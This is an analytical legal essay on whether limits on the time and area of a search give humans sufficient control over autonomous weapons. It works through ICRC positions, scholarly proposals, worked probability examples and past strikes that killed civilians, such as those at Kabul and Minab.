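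Watching a target for longer corrects a false belief only if the target would act differently if the belief were true. Suppose a crew initially thinks a driver is equally likely to be an attacker or an innocent man. He makes three stops, and the crew considers each stop twice as likely for an attacker. The odds rise from 1:1 to 8:1, so the crew is now 89% sure he is an attacker. But if an innocent man, such as an aid worker, would have been just as likely to make those stops, they are not evidence and the probability is still 50%. Three more hours of the same video would increase the crew's confidence without improving its accuracy.

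The crews also missed a child who, Said told reporters, was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch but easy to overlook. There was still time to stop the strike if somebody had noticed the child and passed that on. The Pentagon admitted the Kabul error and described its operations in less than a month, which the Associated Press contrasts with the long silence over Minab.

### What larger studies count

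Journalists and investigators choose cases like these because they are terrible or unusually well documented, so these four can't show how often each cause occurs. Larger studies can, to some extent. CNA found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan, which suggests that the Kabul strike was not unusual. Larry Lewis, who founded CNA's centre for autonomy and AI and has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". On this view, the main remedy is to test assumptions and check the results of strikes, whether people or machines propose the targets.

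For *The Uncounted* (2017), an investigation of the air war against Islamic State, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, a rate more than 31 times what the coalition acknowledged. In about half of those deadly strikes, they could find no Islamic State target nearby. They concluded that many of these strikes were based on poor or outdated intelligence.

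Khan's later investigation for the New York Times, *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), compared more than 1,300 of the military's casualty assessments with what Khan found at sites where civilians had died. The military attributed 4% of cases to misidentification. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The gap may partly reflect which sites Khan could reach. A simpler possible explanation is that a military that misreads a scene before a strike will often misread it again when it reviews the same video.

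These percentages measure different things. CNA's half is a share of casualties in Afghanistan, where many strikes supported troops on the ground, while Khan's 17% is a share of incidents in a different war. "Misidentification" covers a family whom a drone crew mistook for fighters and a house that fighters had left the week before. "Poor or outdated intelligence" combines the same two causes. None of these figures separates them, which would require a study to record when someone last observed each fact.

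The figures also don't show how risk rises as information ages. Measuring that would require knowing how old the information was for both the strikes that went well and those that killed civilians. Suppose 80% of the strikes that hit civilians relied on information more than a month old, but so did 80% of all strikes. Strikes based on the older information would then have been no more likely to hit civilians than the others.

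All four strikes also had human operators or planners who chose a particular building or car before the weapon was launched. In Minab, the information was about ten years old when they made that choice. A Tomahawk takes roughly an hour to fly 900 km, so limiting its flight time would not have saved anyone at the school. In Kabul, the missile was in the air for well under two minutes. None of these weapons searched an area for whatever matched a target profile, so the strikes don't show how quickly a sound judgment fails between activation and impact. They do show that the information a commander has at activation can already be wrong. If a searching weapon had been sent to Minab with a profile for military buildings based on the same database, it would have started with the same ten-year-old error, and more hours of searching could only have made the error worse.

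## Why does the ICRC say that time and area must be limited?

In Minab and Kabul, people chose the target and were still wrong about it. With an autonomous weapon, nobody chooses the particular target, so the ICRC argues that commanders can obey the law only if they strictly limit what the weapon may attack, where, and for how long. It set out the legal reasoning in its October 2025 position paper.

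### The argument

The reasoning has five steps:

1. People must judge whether an attack is lawful, and they can't hand that judgment over to a machine.
2. With an autonomous weapon they have to judge before activation, because afterwards the weapon selects and strikes targets without them.
3. At that moment they don't know what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.
4. They must therefore make sure that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. They must also allow for all relevant changes that they can reasonably foresee.
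5. They can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

The first step rests partly on the wording of the law and partly on the kind of judgment the law requires. Additional Protocol I places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a weapon does neither. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that the rules call for value judgments about a particular situation, not for numbers or technical indicators. Machines can do technical work, such as matching a shape to a profile, but a person has to decide whether that work is good enough for the attack in question. Governments largely accept this in general terms. Government experts meeting under the CCW affirmed in 2019 that human judgment is essential to lawful use, and 70 states made a similar statement at the UN in 2022.

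The second step assumes that an attack begins when the user activates the weapon, which some lawyers dispute.

The fifth step singles out time and area because the number of situations a user has to vouch for grows with both. Suppose 40 vehicles in a district of 50 square kilometres match the target profile, and the surroundings of each need a new assessment every quarter of an hour. A user who activates the weapon for four hours has to vouch for 40 × 16 = 640 combinations of vehicle and quarter-hour. Confining the weapon to an eighth of the district for one hour leaves 5 × 4 = 20. Because the two reductions multiply, making both helps far more than making either alone.

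The user doesn't always have to judge each combination separately. A single judgment covers all 40 vehicles if they are tanks in an empty desert, but each vehicle may need its own if they are lorries in a town. The number of possible strikes therefore matters less than how much they differ, which is why the ICRC never treats time and area as the only variables. It argues that changes could invalidate the user's assessment, and that the likelihood and scale of these changes "increase with the size of the area, the duration of the operation" and how dynamic the situation is. The last factor explains why a city block can be riskier to search than a large stretch of sea.

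### What the argument means for each rule

The example of the requisitioned vehicle concerns distinction, because the vehicle is a military objective only while it takes soldiers to the front. Someone who activates a weapon against such vehicles at 09:00 and leaves it active for four hours would need to know at 09:00 what each vehicle will be carrying until 13:00.

In the example of the utility trucks, soldiers and fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape at the same time. A shorter search reduces the chance that a requisitioned vehicle returns to civilian use before the strike, but it does much less to protect civilian trucks already on the road, since the weapon could strike one in the first minute of the search. To protect those trucks, the user has to move or shrink the search area, or stop targeting trucks.

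Users can't avoid the problem by declaring all such vehicles military in advance. The ICRC rejects this "sweeping or anticipatory" classification, except to some extent for objects that are military by nature. It cites an International Law Association study group, which argued that classifying objects this way would negate the duty to keep validating a proposed target.

If a user activates a weapon against enemy troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, the ICRC regards this as an indiscriminate attack, which IHL forbids. It takes the same view if the user doesn't know whether anything besides military vehicles could trigger a strike. Users also have to understand how darkness, weather and enemy deception affect the sensors. A long search makes this harder too, because a weapon that recognises tanks well in the afternoon may still be searching after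 dark.

To judge proportionality, users must forecast the harm around a target that they haven't identified. The forecast must include any reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as the consequences of cutting a city's power supply, however far away or long after the strike it occurs. The expected military advantage can also change before the strike.

Several states, including Australia, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, hold that attackers may weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this when the strikes belong together. If loitering munitions attack radars as part of a larger air assault on an air-defence system, the attacker may assess the advantage of each strike in the context of that assault. But the whole must be a finite event with defined limits, and the advantage of an unrelated strike must be assessed separately. Otherwise, a longer patrol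 would let an attacker weigh the combined advantage of more and more strikes against the civilian harm from only one of them.

On precautions, the ICRC compares the autonomous weapon with the alternatives. Some weapons strike too fast for anyone to intervene, and some leave no opportunity to warn civilians. Neither fact excuses an attacker who could feasibly have used another weapon that allowed the intervention or the warning, and the rules may require the attacker to use that weapon instead. Orders issued in advance aren't enough by themselves, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after the orders go out.

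### From a list of factors to a legal requirement

The ICRC has described time and area as relevant for about ten years, but it explained their legal force more recently. In March 2016 it brought together representatives of 20 states and 14 individual experts. One participant argued that what counts as a lawful target can vary with time and context, so controlling the space and time in which a weapon operates was essential to human control. Richard Moyes of Article 36 described an attack as a unit of military action limited in time and space. He feared that weapons that search for targets over a wide area would expand that unit until nobody could judge it.

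The ICRC's background paper for the meeting listed seven operational factors that affect human control, including a weapon's mobility and how long it acts, but did not yet derive specific limits from them. The meeting also left open whether users must assess legality at activation or before each strike. A month later, in *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), the ICRC wrote that opinions on these weapons, including its own, were still evolving.

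In their 2020 report for the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and colleagues treated activation as the start of an attack and argued that the attack is lawful only if the user's assumptions about the target and its surroundings remain valid. They noted that an autonomous weapon may strike hours, weeks or even months after activation, at a place the user did not choose, and that the user understands less about the result as the time and distance between activation and strike grow. They held that the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects. They did not say whether states should adopt binding rules or rely on standards and good practice.

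The ICRC (2021) answered that question by calling for new binding rules, including limits on duration, area and scale intended partly "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". In March 2024 it supplied draft treaty language in its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*. It explained there that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself at every stage. A weapon that nobody steers can therefore be lawful if its user can predict and limit what it will do.

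The 2025 paper kept the same list of limits and explained at greater length why the law calls for them. The wording of one limit has changed twice. In 2021 the ICRC proposed limits on the situations of use, "such as" keeping the weapons to places without civilians. The 2024 draft only mentioned avoiding "concentrations of civilians or civilian objects". In 2025 the ICRC again proposed keeping the weapons to places where no civilians or civilian objects are present, but introduced this limit with "namely" instead of "such as". A country track used by two people an hour would probably satisfy the 2024 wording but not the 2025 wording.

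### The recommended limits

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects a user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends a combination of limits. The table shows how each limit supports the user's judgment and which problems remain if it is used alone.

| Limit | How it helps | What can still go wrong |
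|---|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | The target's legal status is unlikely to change | A tank may be parked beside a block of flats |
| Shorter duration | Facts have less time to change | The facts may have been wrong at activation |
| Smaller area | The user has fewer objects and places to assess | The area may be a crowded market |
| Fewer strikes | The weapon can do less harm before someone reassesses | The first strike may be the unlawful one |
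| No civilians or civilian objects present | The weapon has no civilians or civilian look-alikes to hit | People may arrive later |
| Effective supervision and the ability to intervene | A person can act on new information | The link may fail, or the operator may react too late |

The limits on duration and on civilian presence depend on each other most closely. A user can confirm that a valley is empty at activation, but that confirmation becomes less reliable with every hour in which somebody could walk in. A time limit also needs a check on civilian presence, because even an hour is far too long in a market. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that limits on the weapon itself are unlikely to be enough in most combat, and that a weapon which operates for a long time needs a narrower target profile, a tighter area and stricter control of its surroundings. A workshop exercise for their report,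 using fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, suggested that no single combination of limits would suit every attack.

If supervision isn't feasible, the ICRC wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself. As a backup, the ICRC's 2024 draft would require such weapons to depend on a part, such as a battery, that runs out irreversibly. That would limit how long each weapon could stay active even if its software failed.

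Requiring that no civilians be present goes further than the five steps. The proportionality rule can permit a strike on a lawful target even if it is likely to break a farmer's fence. The ICRC acknowledges that its limits would add to existing rules, and points out that states have often restricted weapons that soldiers could sometimes use lawfully.

Some governments and lawyers think existing law needs no additions. At the 2016 meeting, one participant argued that it was sufficient if states did better at reviewing new weapons before fielding them. Another replied that states conduct these reviews alone and with little transparency, and that the law is open to different interpretations. The ICRC similarly argues that a treaty would bring certainty, because states disagree about which limits the law already contains. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) finds no "straightforward answers"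 in existing law on how to control weapons when a commander doesn't know where or when they will strike. This disagreement is a good reason to negotiate, but it also makes it harder to argue that all the proposed limits follow from rules states have already accepted.

### Every possible strike or every foreseeable one

At its most demanding, the ICRC's text requires users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law. If this is taken literally, no autonomous weapon could meet the standard, because any sensor can fail, and neither could most other weapons, because bombs sometimes miss. The rest of the text is less absolute, requiring users to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes and to predict the weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". Boulanin and colleagues accept that a user may sometimes reasonably assume that everything matching the profile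 will be a lawful target, for example when the profile covers only incoming missiles or warships.

Even with those qualifications, the phrase stops users from averaging expected civilian deaths across lawful and unlawful strikes. Suppose ten enemy troop carriers are in the search area, and a weapon with one warhead is equally likely to strike any of them. Nine stand in open fields, where a strike would kill no civilians. The tenth stands beside a house, and a strike on it would kill 20. Assume, for illustration, that up to five civilian deaths would not be excessive for one carrier. A user who averages over all ten expects two deaths and approves the attack. On the ICRC's reading, the user must refuse because one of the foreseeable strikes would be unlawful.

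The ICRC has the better argument on averaging, although the proportionality rule concerns expected harm and the casualty tables that armed forces use for ordinary bombs are themselves averages. Averaging has two consequences that are hard to defend. A commander who may not bomb the tenth carrier on purpose could lawfully destroy it by sending a weapon that picks one of the ten. And if the commander enlarged the area to take in 90 more carriers in open fields, the expected number of deaths would fall from two to 0.2, even though the people in the house would still be exposed to the weapon. Averaging therefore gives the wrong incentive, because it makes an attack easier to justify as the user knows less about the target. In this example, the commander could avoid the problem by keeping the weapon away from the house, which may require only a small change to the boundary.

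The ICRC gives no figure for how likely an unlawful strike has to be before it counts as foreseeable. Suppose a civilian truck that matches the profile crosses the area once every 100 hours on average, and the weapon would attack it. In a four-hour search, the chance of a crossing is 1 − exp(−0.04), or about 4%. The user can imagine this happening but wouldn't expect it. In a 100-hour search, the chance is 63%, and a reasonable user would expect it. A strict reading of "foreseeable" forbids both searches, and a lenient one forbids only the longer. Both readings limit how long a search can last, but the strict one allows much less time.

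A standard of foresight could also benefit users who avoid gathering information, because someone who has never watched a road would not foresee trucks on it. The ICRC's account largely prevents this. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to obtain timely information, and it treats activating a weapon without knowing what might trigger it as indiscriminate.

### Human updates after activation

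The second step, that people can judge legality only before activation, is too strong if it means that human judgment ends there. The commander of C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds aimed at military bases, can switch it off at any time. A speaker told the ICRC's 2016 meeting that C-RAM's computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out where the guns may fire. The time since activation is therefore a poor measure of how old the system's information about aircraft positions is. The speaker also said there had been no reports of collateral damage in the previous 11 years.

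The ICRC's own recommendations depend on human judgment after activation, because a supervisor has to decide when to intervene. Its position is consistent if the second step means only that users must not rely on that later judgment. An autonomous weapon can strike without anyone's approval, so a strike goes ahead if the supervisor is looking elsewhere.

Boulanin and colleagues think the law requires supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings, but they describe several ways supervision can fail. The enemy can jam the link, and a command can take from milliseconds to minutes to reach the weapon and take effect. People also concentrate less well the longer they watch, which is another reason to keep a time limit even under supervision. The limit need not cover the whole flight, however. They suggest that a weapon may need less supervision on the way to its search area than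 when it is armed and searching.

A designer could make the weapon stop attacking whenever it loses contact with its operator. Each strike would then rest on a recent judgment, as long as the operator was paying attention. But the ICRC notes that proponents value autonomous weapons partly because they can continue an attack after the enemy has cut communications. Those later strikes depend on what the user knew when the link failed, so the argument for a time limit still applies.

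Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, told the 2016 meeting about the many decisions that people make before activation, when they select targets, choose a weapon and restrict where and when it may operate. On this view, the targeting process as a whole can remain under human control even if nobody approves the individual strike. Defina replies in effect that earlier decisions can't replace control at the point of use. The two positions still overlap, because Ekelhof's examples of control include limits on time and space.

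### What better sensors would change

Some experts believe that technology will overcome the problem. Boulanin and colleagues report that participants at their 2019 workshop were divided. One group held that more sophisticated weapons could take on more tasks and would need less human control during an attack, a view the report illustrates with work by the lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher. The other group held that the law requires human value judgments however good the weapon is. A speaker at the 2016 meeting gave some reason for optimism about machines, observing that a machine could wait longer than a soldier for signs of a person's status before attacking.

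The ICRC replies that a technical feature such as a sensor-based fuze doesn't in itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. But a user can still rely on such a feature as evidence. If tests show that a weapon reliably holds fire when people are close to the target, an unlawful strike is less likely, and the user may be able to justify a longer search. A person still makes the legal judgment, based on a prediction of how the weapon will behave.

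How much longer the search can last depends on what the sensor can detect. If unlawful strikes would otherwise occur at a steady rate, and the sensor prevents a share *s* of them, the search can last 1/(1 − *s*) times as long at the same risk. A sensor that prevents 80% of them allows a search five times as long. One that prevents 20% allows a search only a quarter longer, which could easily be the case if the main danger is hitting a family out of sight inside a building. The five steps therefore support limits that vary with the weapon and the place, not one maximum number of hours.

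The ICRC also disputes proponents' claim that autonomous weapons will be more precise than soldiers and will obey the law better. It argues that people are responsible in both cases, so the proper comparison is between people who choose the targets they attack and people who use weapons without choosing the targets. It concludes that autonomy makes a commander's legal task harder and weakens precision.

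The comparison is sensible, but it doesn't always give that result. A commander without a loitering munition might fire artillery at a launcher's last known position, and the shells could kill more civilians than a munition that finds the launcher where it is now. The duty to choose the least harmful feasible weapon could then favour the munition, just as it favours a weapon with an operator in other cases. Even then, the commander would have no reason to let the munition search for longer, or over a larger area, than it needs to find the launcher.

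## Do time and area measure human control?

The ICRC wants limits on time and area so that users can judge an attack before it begins. Some lawyers use time and area to gauge how much control a person has over a weapon. Most of them are trying to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that the advocacy group Article 36 introduced in 2013, according to Ford's *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*. Many governments support the idea but have never agreed on a definition, and some dislike the wording. The United States prefers to speak of appropriate human judgment, and the United Kingdom of an "intelligent partnership" between people and machines. If hours and square kilometres do measure human control, they would be much easier to apply than any of these phrases.

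### Cook's three factors

The most explicit proposal comes from Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*. Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, wants the officials who review a weapon to assess three factors:

1. the longest time that could pass between the loss of direct human control and a strike
2. the area in which the weapon may strike, and what sort of territory it is
3. the weapon's "discernment", meaning how well it can tell lawful targets and their surroundings from everything else, and how much it has to establish before it strikes

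On this definition, an operator has direct control for as long as they can abort or divert the attack. Reviewers weigh the factors together, so a weapon that does badly on one or two of them must do well on the rest. Cook assigns no points or weights to the factors but applies the test to three examples.

| | Time without control | Area | Discernment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | Practically unlimited | A few feet for one mine, but armies usually lay many over a large area | Very low, since a child or a goat can set it off | Likely to fail |
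| AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile | Several minutes | Within about 100 km of the launch, high in the air | High, since it tracks the aircraft that the pilot designated | Scores much higher than the mine |
| ACTUV, a planned submarine-hunting vessel | Up to 90 days | Possibly huge stretches of ocean | Unknown, but presumably designed to recognise enemy submarines | Somewhere between the other two |

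Mines can pass in one situation, when an army lays them only where there are no civilians, such as in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. The second factor can then make up for the other two. Cook adds that the army must remove the mines as soon as the conflict ends or civilians begin to enter. Somebody therefore has to keep watching the area, because the mines can still work after civilians arrive and the area's good score no longer holds. Soviet forces laid more than 600,000 mines in Afghanistan, and Cook attributes more than 23,000 deaths to them since 1979.

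The size of an area matters when the weapon picks its own target there, and the missile example shows that range is a poor measure of that area. A circle with a radius of 100 km covers about 31,000 square kilometres, more than 600 times the area of the district that the loitering munition searched in the earlier example. Yet the pilot has more control over the missile's target than the user has over the munition's, because the pilot chose which aircraft to attack.

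The vessel's 90 days are similarly misleading. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) note that the vessel's designers initially intended it to need an operator's approval before attacking. With that requirement, the 90 days would be time spent sailing alone. The period that concerns Cook would start only once the operator had approved an attack and could no longer call it off.

It makes sense to let better discernment offset a larger search area. As the calculations of false attack rates showed, a weapon that misreads a tenth as many look-alikes can search ten times the area at the same risk. Discernment is less reliable at offsetting the passage of time. An excellent engine sensor can't detect that a requisitioned lorry went back to carrying civilians two hours ago. Cook would presumably reply that discernment includes the circumstances of the strike, so a weapon that can't detect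 the change shouldn't score highly. That is fair, but reviewers would then have to list which facts the sensor can and can't check, and a single score would hide the difference.

Cook admits that governments could exploit the grey area and that arguments over the weights might never end, but responds that proportionality is just as vague and that judges are used to tests with several factors. Judges, however, apply such tests after the event, with time to hear both sides. An officer who has to decide quickly whether a better sensor justifies another two hours of searching would get little help from Cook's test.

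### Skill and understanding

Ford, a US Army lawyer, names three dimensions of control: a weapon's effects, space and time. An attacker controls an ordinary bomb by choosing its size and where and when to drop it. The user of an autonomous weapon can similarly fit a smaller warhead, set a boundary and let the weapon operate only for short periods. Distance by itself doesn't reduce control, since a cruise missile fired from 1,000 miles away may be more accurate than an artillery shell fired from ten miles away. Ford also sees no legal difference between steering a weapon by hand and steering it through a program, as long as the program's behavior is reasonably certain in the place where it is used.

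Ford cites William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, for this last point. Boothby wrote in 2009 that attackers can take the required precautions either by keeping a person in the loop or by programming the timing, location, objective and means of the attack in advance. Programming the attack in advance is reasonable for a ten-minute flight but difficult for a search of many hours, because the planner has to anticipate at launch whatever a person in the loop would have noticed along the way.

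Ford adds two preconditions that time and area don't measure. The operator must have the skill to use the weapon, and the interface must let the operator direct it. On skill, Ford cites a RAND study of soldiers who operated the Patriot air-defence system. Those with higher scores on a standardised test could be expected to destroy more hostile aircraft, waste fewer missiles and lose less of what they were defending. On the interface, Ford cites a 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The study described airline accidents of the 1990s in which the crew was continuing to approach the runway while the flight computer was carrying out a go-around. Those pilots knew where the aircraft was and how long it had been flying, but they misunderstood what the computer would do next.

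Two operators could therefore have different degrees of control over the same weapon in the same district for the same four hours. Article 36 reaches a similar conclusion by considering the target profile. It proposes that users have a duty to understand what matches the profile, including civilian objects, and that a weapon not be able to alter its profile during use. If a user doesn't know what will trigger a strike, confining the weapon to one square kilometre for ten minutes limits the damage it can do but doesn't give the user control over what it hits.

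### When does the clock start?

A time limit also needs a starting point, and lawyers disagree about where it is. In a 2021 report for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac list three questions that governments have yet to answer in detail. How far in advance may a user make the judgments that the law requires? When may the user assume that these judgments are still valid after activation? Must the user make new ones while the weapon is operating?

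The prevailing view is that there is no general rule for how close to the strike the judgment has to be. It has to be closer the more dynamic and unpredictable the surroundings are, and the more likely it is that civilians are present. A minority of states and experts go further and read the duty of constant care for civilians as an indirect requirement to supervise the weapon throughout. Their opponents reply that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that constant supervision would rule out many missiles that nobody can recall after launch.

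The length of an attack depends on when it starts, which is disputed. Suppose a unit activates a loitering munition at 09:00. The munition enters its search area at 10:00, selects a lorry ten seconds before noon and strikes it at noon. The attack lasted three hours if it began at activation, two hours if it began when the munition started searching, and ten seconds if it began when the munition selected the lorry. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac find some support for counting from activation in the CCW's rules on landmines, which treat placing a mine as using it. But the three allow for an exception when a weapon is activated outside its search area. The United States told the CCW in 2019 that activation alone might not be an attack.

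Any measure of control based on time also depends on when the counting starts. Schmitt and Thurnher, who taught law at the US Naval War College, oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, but they accept that as time passes after a person last programmed the weapon, the risk of results the commander didn't anticipate grows and the decision to use it generally becomes less reasonable. They count from the last programming, whereas Cook counts from when the operator loses the ability to abort.

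A few more events in the example show how far the clocks can diverge. A reconnaissance flight covered the district at 06:00. At 09:30 the operator changed the target profile without any new information, and at 10:30 the enemy jammed the link.

| What starts the clock | Who uses it | Time elapsed at the noon strike |
|---|---|---|
| Last observation of the district | Information age, as defined earlier | 6 hours |
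| Activation | The ICRC, for its limit on duration | 3 hours |
| Last programming by a person | Schmitt and Thurnher | 2½ hours |
| Loss of the ability to abort | Cook | 1½ hours |

Only the first clock shows how old the facts are. If the link had worked until 11:59 but nobody had looked at the video, Cook's figure would have fallen to one minute, and the commander's knowledge of who was in the district would still have been six hours old. Cook's clock is useful because it shows how long people could not have stopped the weapon, even if they had learned of a good reason to.

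### Trade-offs, ceilings or signs of foresight

Cook lets reviewers trade time and area against each other and against discernment. The ICRC comes closer to setting a separate limit for each, since it recommends limiting several variables at once. Article 36 also proposes a separate duty for each, but it would judge both by whether they let the commander meet the legal obligations for that attack. It says such limits help people have adequate information but don't ensure it by themselves. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac put the most weight on whether the user can reasonably foresee how a change in circumstances might lead to an unlawful strike. On that reading, a long search or a large area is mainly a sign that the user will be less able to foresee this.

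A small calculation helps to decide between these readings. Some of the user's beliefs about the area are already wrong at activation. Let *e* be the number of such errors per square kilometre. Other beliefs become wrong later, at a rate of *c* per square kilometre per hour. For an area *A* and a search lasting *t* hours,

expected number of wrong beliefs by the end = *eA* + *cAt*

With 0.02 errors per square kilometre at the start, and 0.01 new ones per square kilometre per hour, a four-hour search of 50 square kilometres ends with an average of 1 + 2 = 3 wrong beliefs. Halving the area reduces this to 1.5. Halving the time reduces it only to 2, because a shorter search does nothing about the errors that were there at the start. Time and area can thus partly replace each other, as Cook assumes, but they are not interchangeable, and in this model a smaller area always helps at least as much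 as a proportionally shorter search. (Not every wrong belief leads to a wrong strike, and the formula assumes that errors are spread evenly.)

How bad the result is depends just as much on *e* and *c*, which reflect the place and the user's knowledge of it. A user with better information can reduce *e* without changing the search. This supports the view that time and area are signs of foresight.

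Control requires more than foresight. A user might correctly predict that a weapon will hit a bus and be unable to prevent it. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac write that lawful use also requires the user to be able to limit the weapon's effects, and investigators to be able to trace those effects to the people responsible. Boundaries and time limits are among the simplest ways to limit effects, and records can show whether they were followed. A log can show that a weapon searched for five hours when the orders allowed two, but it is harder to establish what the user could have foreseen. This is a practical reason to set fixed limits, even if time and area are only rough measures of control.

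In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, challenges the idea that any settings chosen at activation can be enough. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target attaches to the specific person or object that the weapon will strike, and continues until somebody or something has identified that target. Sari divides the duty into four tasks, which are gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the target is in law, and singling out the individual target. Before launching a search for troop-carrying lorries, a user can do much of the first three tasks for lorries in general, but nobody can single out a particular lorry until the weapon finds one.

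This contradicts the ICRC's position that the user must complete the duty before activation. It also affects proportionality, because the user can't finish weighing the harm of a strike on a target that nobody has yet verified. Tight limits reduce the problem but don't remove it. If only one vehicle could be on the road, for example, there is little left to single out.

The dispute is then about who may complete the duty. If only a person may do so, a weapon that finds its own targets without supervision can't comply, however small its area. Some lawyers think a machine may do it, because the rules on precautions require an analysis but don't specify who must carry it out. In that case the last step is always up to date, but the legal decision about lorries in general is still made before the launch and can go out of date.

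### Weapons have always flown without live information

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz think that some definitions of control require something that has rarely existed in war. They criticize a 2014 proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars and other experts. The proposal would require commanders to have full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any change since they planned the attack, and a means of aborting it quickly. Scharre and Horowitz reply, in a passage that Cook quotes, that people have attacked without perfect live knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, whose stones could not be called back once thrown.

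They are right that live awareness can't be a general condition of lawful attack, because that would make ordinary artillery unlawful. But the example of the thrown stone supports the importance of time and area as much as it undermines it. The thrower aims at a particular spot and the stone lands within seconds, so it can't hit a different victim an hour later.

A cruise missile is a harder case for those who would limit time. Schmitt and Thurnher mention the AGM-129A, which has a range of up to 2,000 miles. At 500 miles an hour, it would take four hours to fly that far, which is as long as the loitering munition can search. But the missile's user knows its destination, so staff can study that one place before the launch, watch it during the flight and choose an hour when few people are there. They can't do this for every road in a district. If elapsed time were the only measure of control,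 the two weapons would count as equally controlled, so this comparison favours measuring area as well.

Armies have also used weapons that governments later came to see as unacceptable or in need of restriction. Article 36 points out that treaties have banned or restricted landmines, and that bombs with sensor-fuzed submunitions face limits on their numbers and active life. The long use of a type of weapon shows that some delay and some ignorance are tolerable, but it doesn't show how much.

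### A longer wait can make a strike safer

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that more time can also reduce the risk to civilians. A weapon that can stay in the air may watch a possible target for a long time, gather evidence about what it is, and strike when few civilians are at risk. Its designers could even program it to hold fire until someone shoots at it, whereas a soldier who waited that long might die. A strict time limit could therefore prevent the behaviour that would protect civilians.

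On the busy road from the earlier example, where 20 people an hour enter the danger zone, waiting can greatly reduce the chance of hitting somebody. If the weapon strikes at a random moment, there is a 63% chance that somebody is in the zone. The zone stays empty for three minutes at a time on average, and occupied for about five. Suppose the weapon can detect people reliably, waits until the last one has left and then takes ten seconds to hit the target. The chance that somebody enters during those ten seconds is about 5%.

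The drawback of waiting is that the target's status can change. But if it changes once every five hours on average, the chance of a change during a five-minute wait is less than 2%, so the extra time is clearly worthwhile.

The objection justifies watching one target for a few more minutes, but not searching for new ones for hours. A weapon that flies on to the next village gathers information about objects nobody has examined before, and no more about the lorry it left behind. A time limit could allow for this by ending the search for new targets after, say, an hour, while letting the weapon watch a target it has already found for a little longer.

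Waiting also works only if the sensor can detect what the weapon is waiting for. Hours of watching don't always correct a false belief, as the Kabul strike showed.

### Sensors that observe the scene last

A related objection is that the age of the commander's information hardly matters, because the weapon's own sensors examine the target seconds before the strike. Schmitt and Thurnher describe sensors that can establish an object's shape, size, speed, material and type of propulsion, listen to its surroundings and intercept its communications. They suggest that a future weapon could estimate from a person's size that they might be a child and treat this as evidence against attacking. A commander might also set in advance how much civilian harm to allow for each type of target, such as one civilian for a tank in intense fighting.

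Fresh sensor readings reduce the risk from some outdated facts. But the main gap, as Schmitt and Thurnher themselves point out, is that the parameters governing how the weapon responds to new sensor data are in most cases fixed at launch or when contact ends. They give the example of parameters based on a pattern of life that has since changed. The weapon then applies assumptions that may be weeks old to a scene its sensors recorded ten seconds earlier.

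A target's value can also change without any visible sign. In their example, destroying a command post early in a conflict brings a greater advantage than destroying it once the enemy is in disarray. Five expected civilian deaths might be acceptable in the first case and excessive in the second. The building looks the same in both, so a weapon that still uses the earlier limit will strike in the second case too.

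Article 36 is wary of weapons that use a second profile to identify things that should prevent a strike, even if the sensors work. Such a weapon might attack a vehicle unless it detects, for example, an ambulance nearby. One of Article 36's two main worries is that the weapon would in practice protect only the people its sensors recognise, although the law presumes that people are civilians in case of doubt. This would shift the burden onto civilians to be recognisable. The other is that commanders might feel free to use force in places they know little about, which could increase the total number of attacks. Article 36 therefore suggests that users should not count on this technology when they judge the risk to civilians. It is less worried about simple cases, such as a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire.

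Its rule is probably too strict if users apply it to every decision. Suppose one of two munitions has passed thorough tests of its ability to hold fire near people, and the other has no such ability. A commander who has to ignore the difference has less reason to choose the safer one, although the law requires attackers to choose the means that cause the least harm. A narrower rule would let commanders prefer the munition with the better sensor, but not treat the sensor as a reason to send it on a longer or wider search. This would deal with the second worry, but it would also forbid some longer searches that would be safe.

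### Empty places and dynamic places

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers can be lawful in the right place. Their examples are an attack on a tank formation in a remote desert and use by warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. Similarly, the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991 were inaccurate, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could have lawfully used them against troops in open desert. Under Cook's second factor, too, a large area of open sea may score better than a few city blocks.

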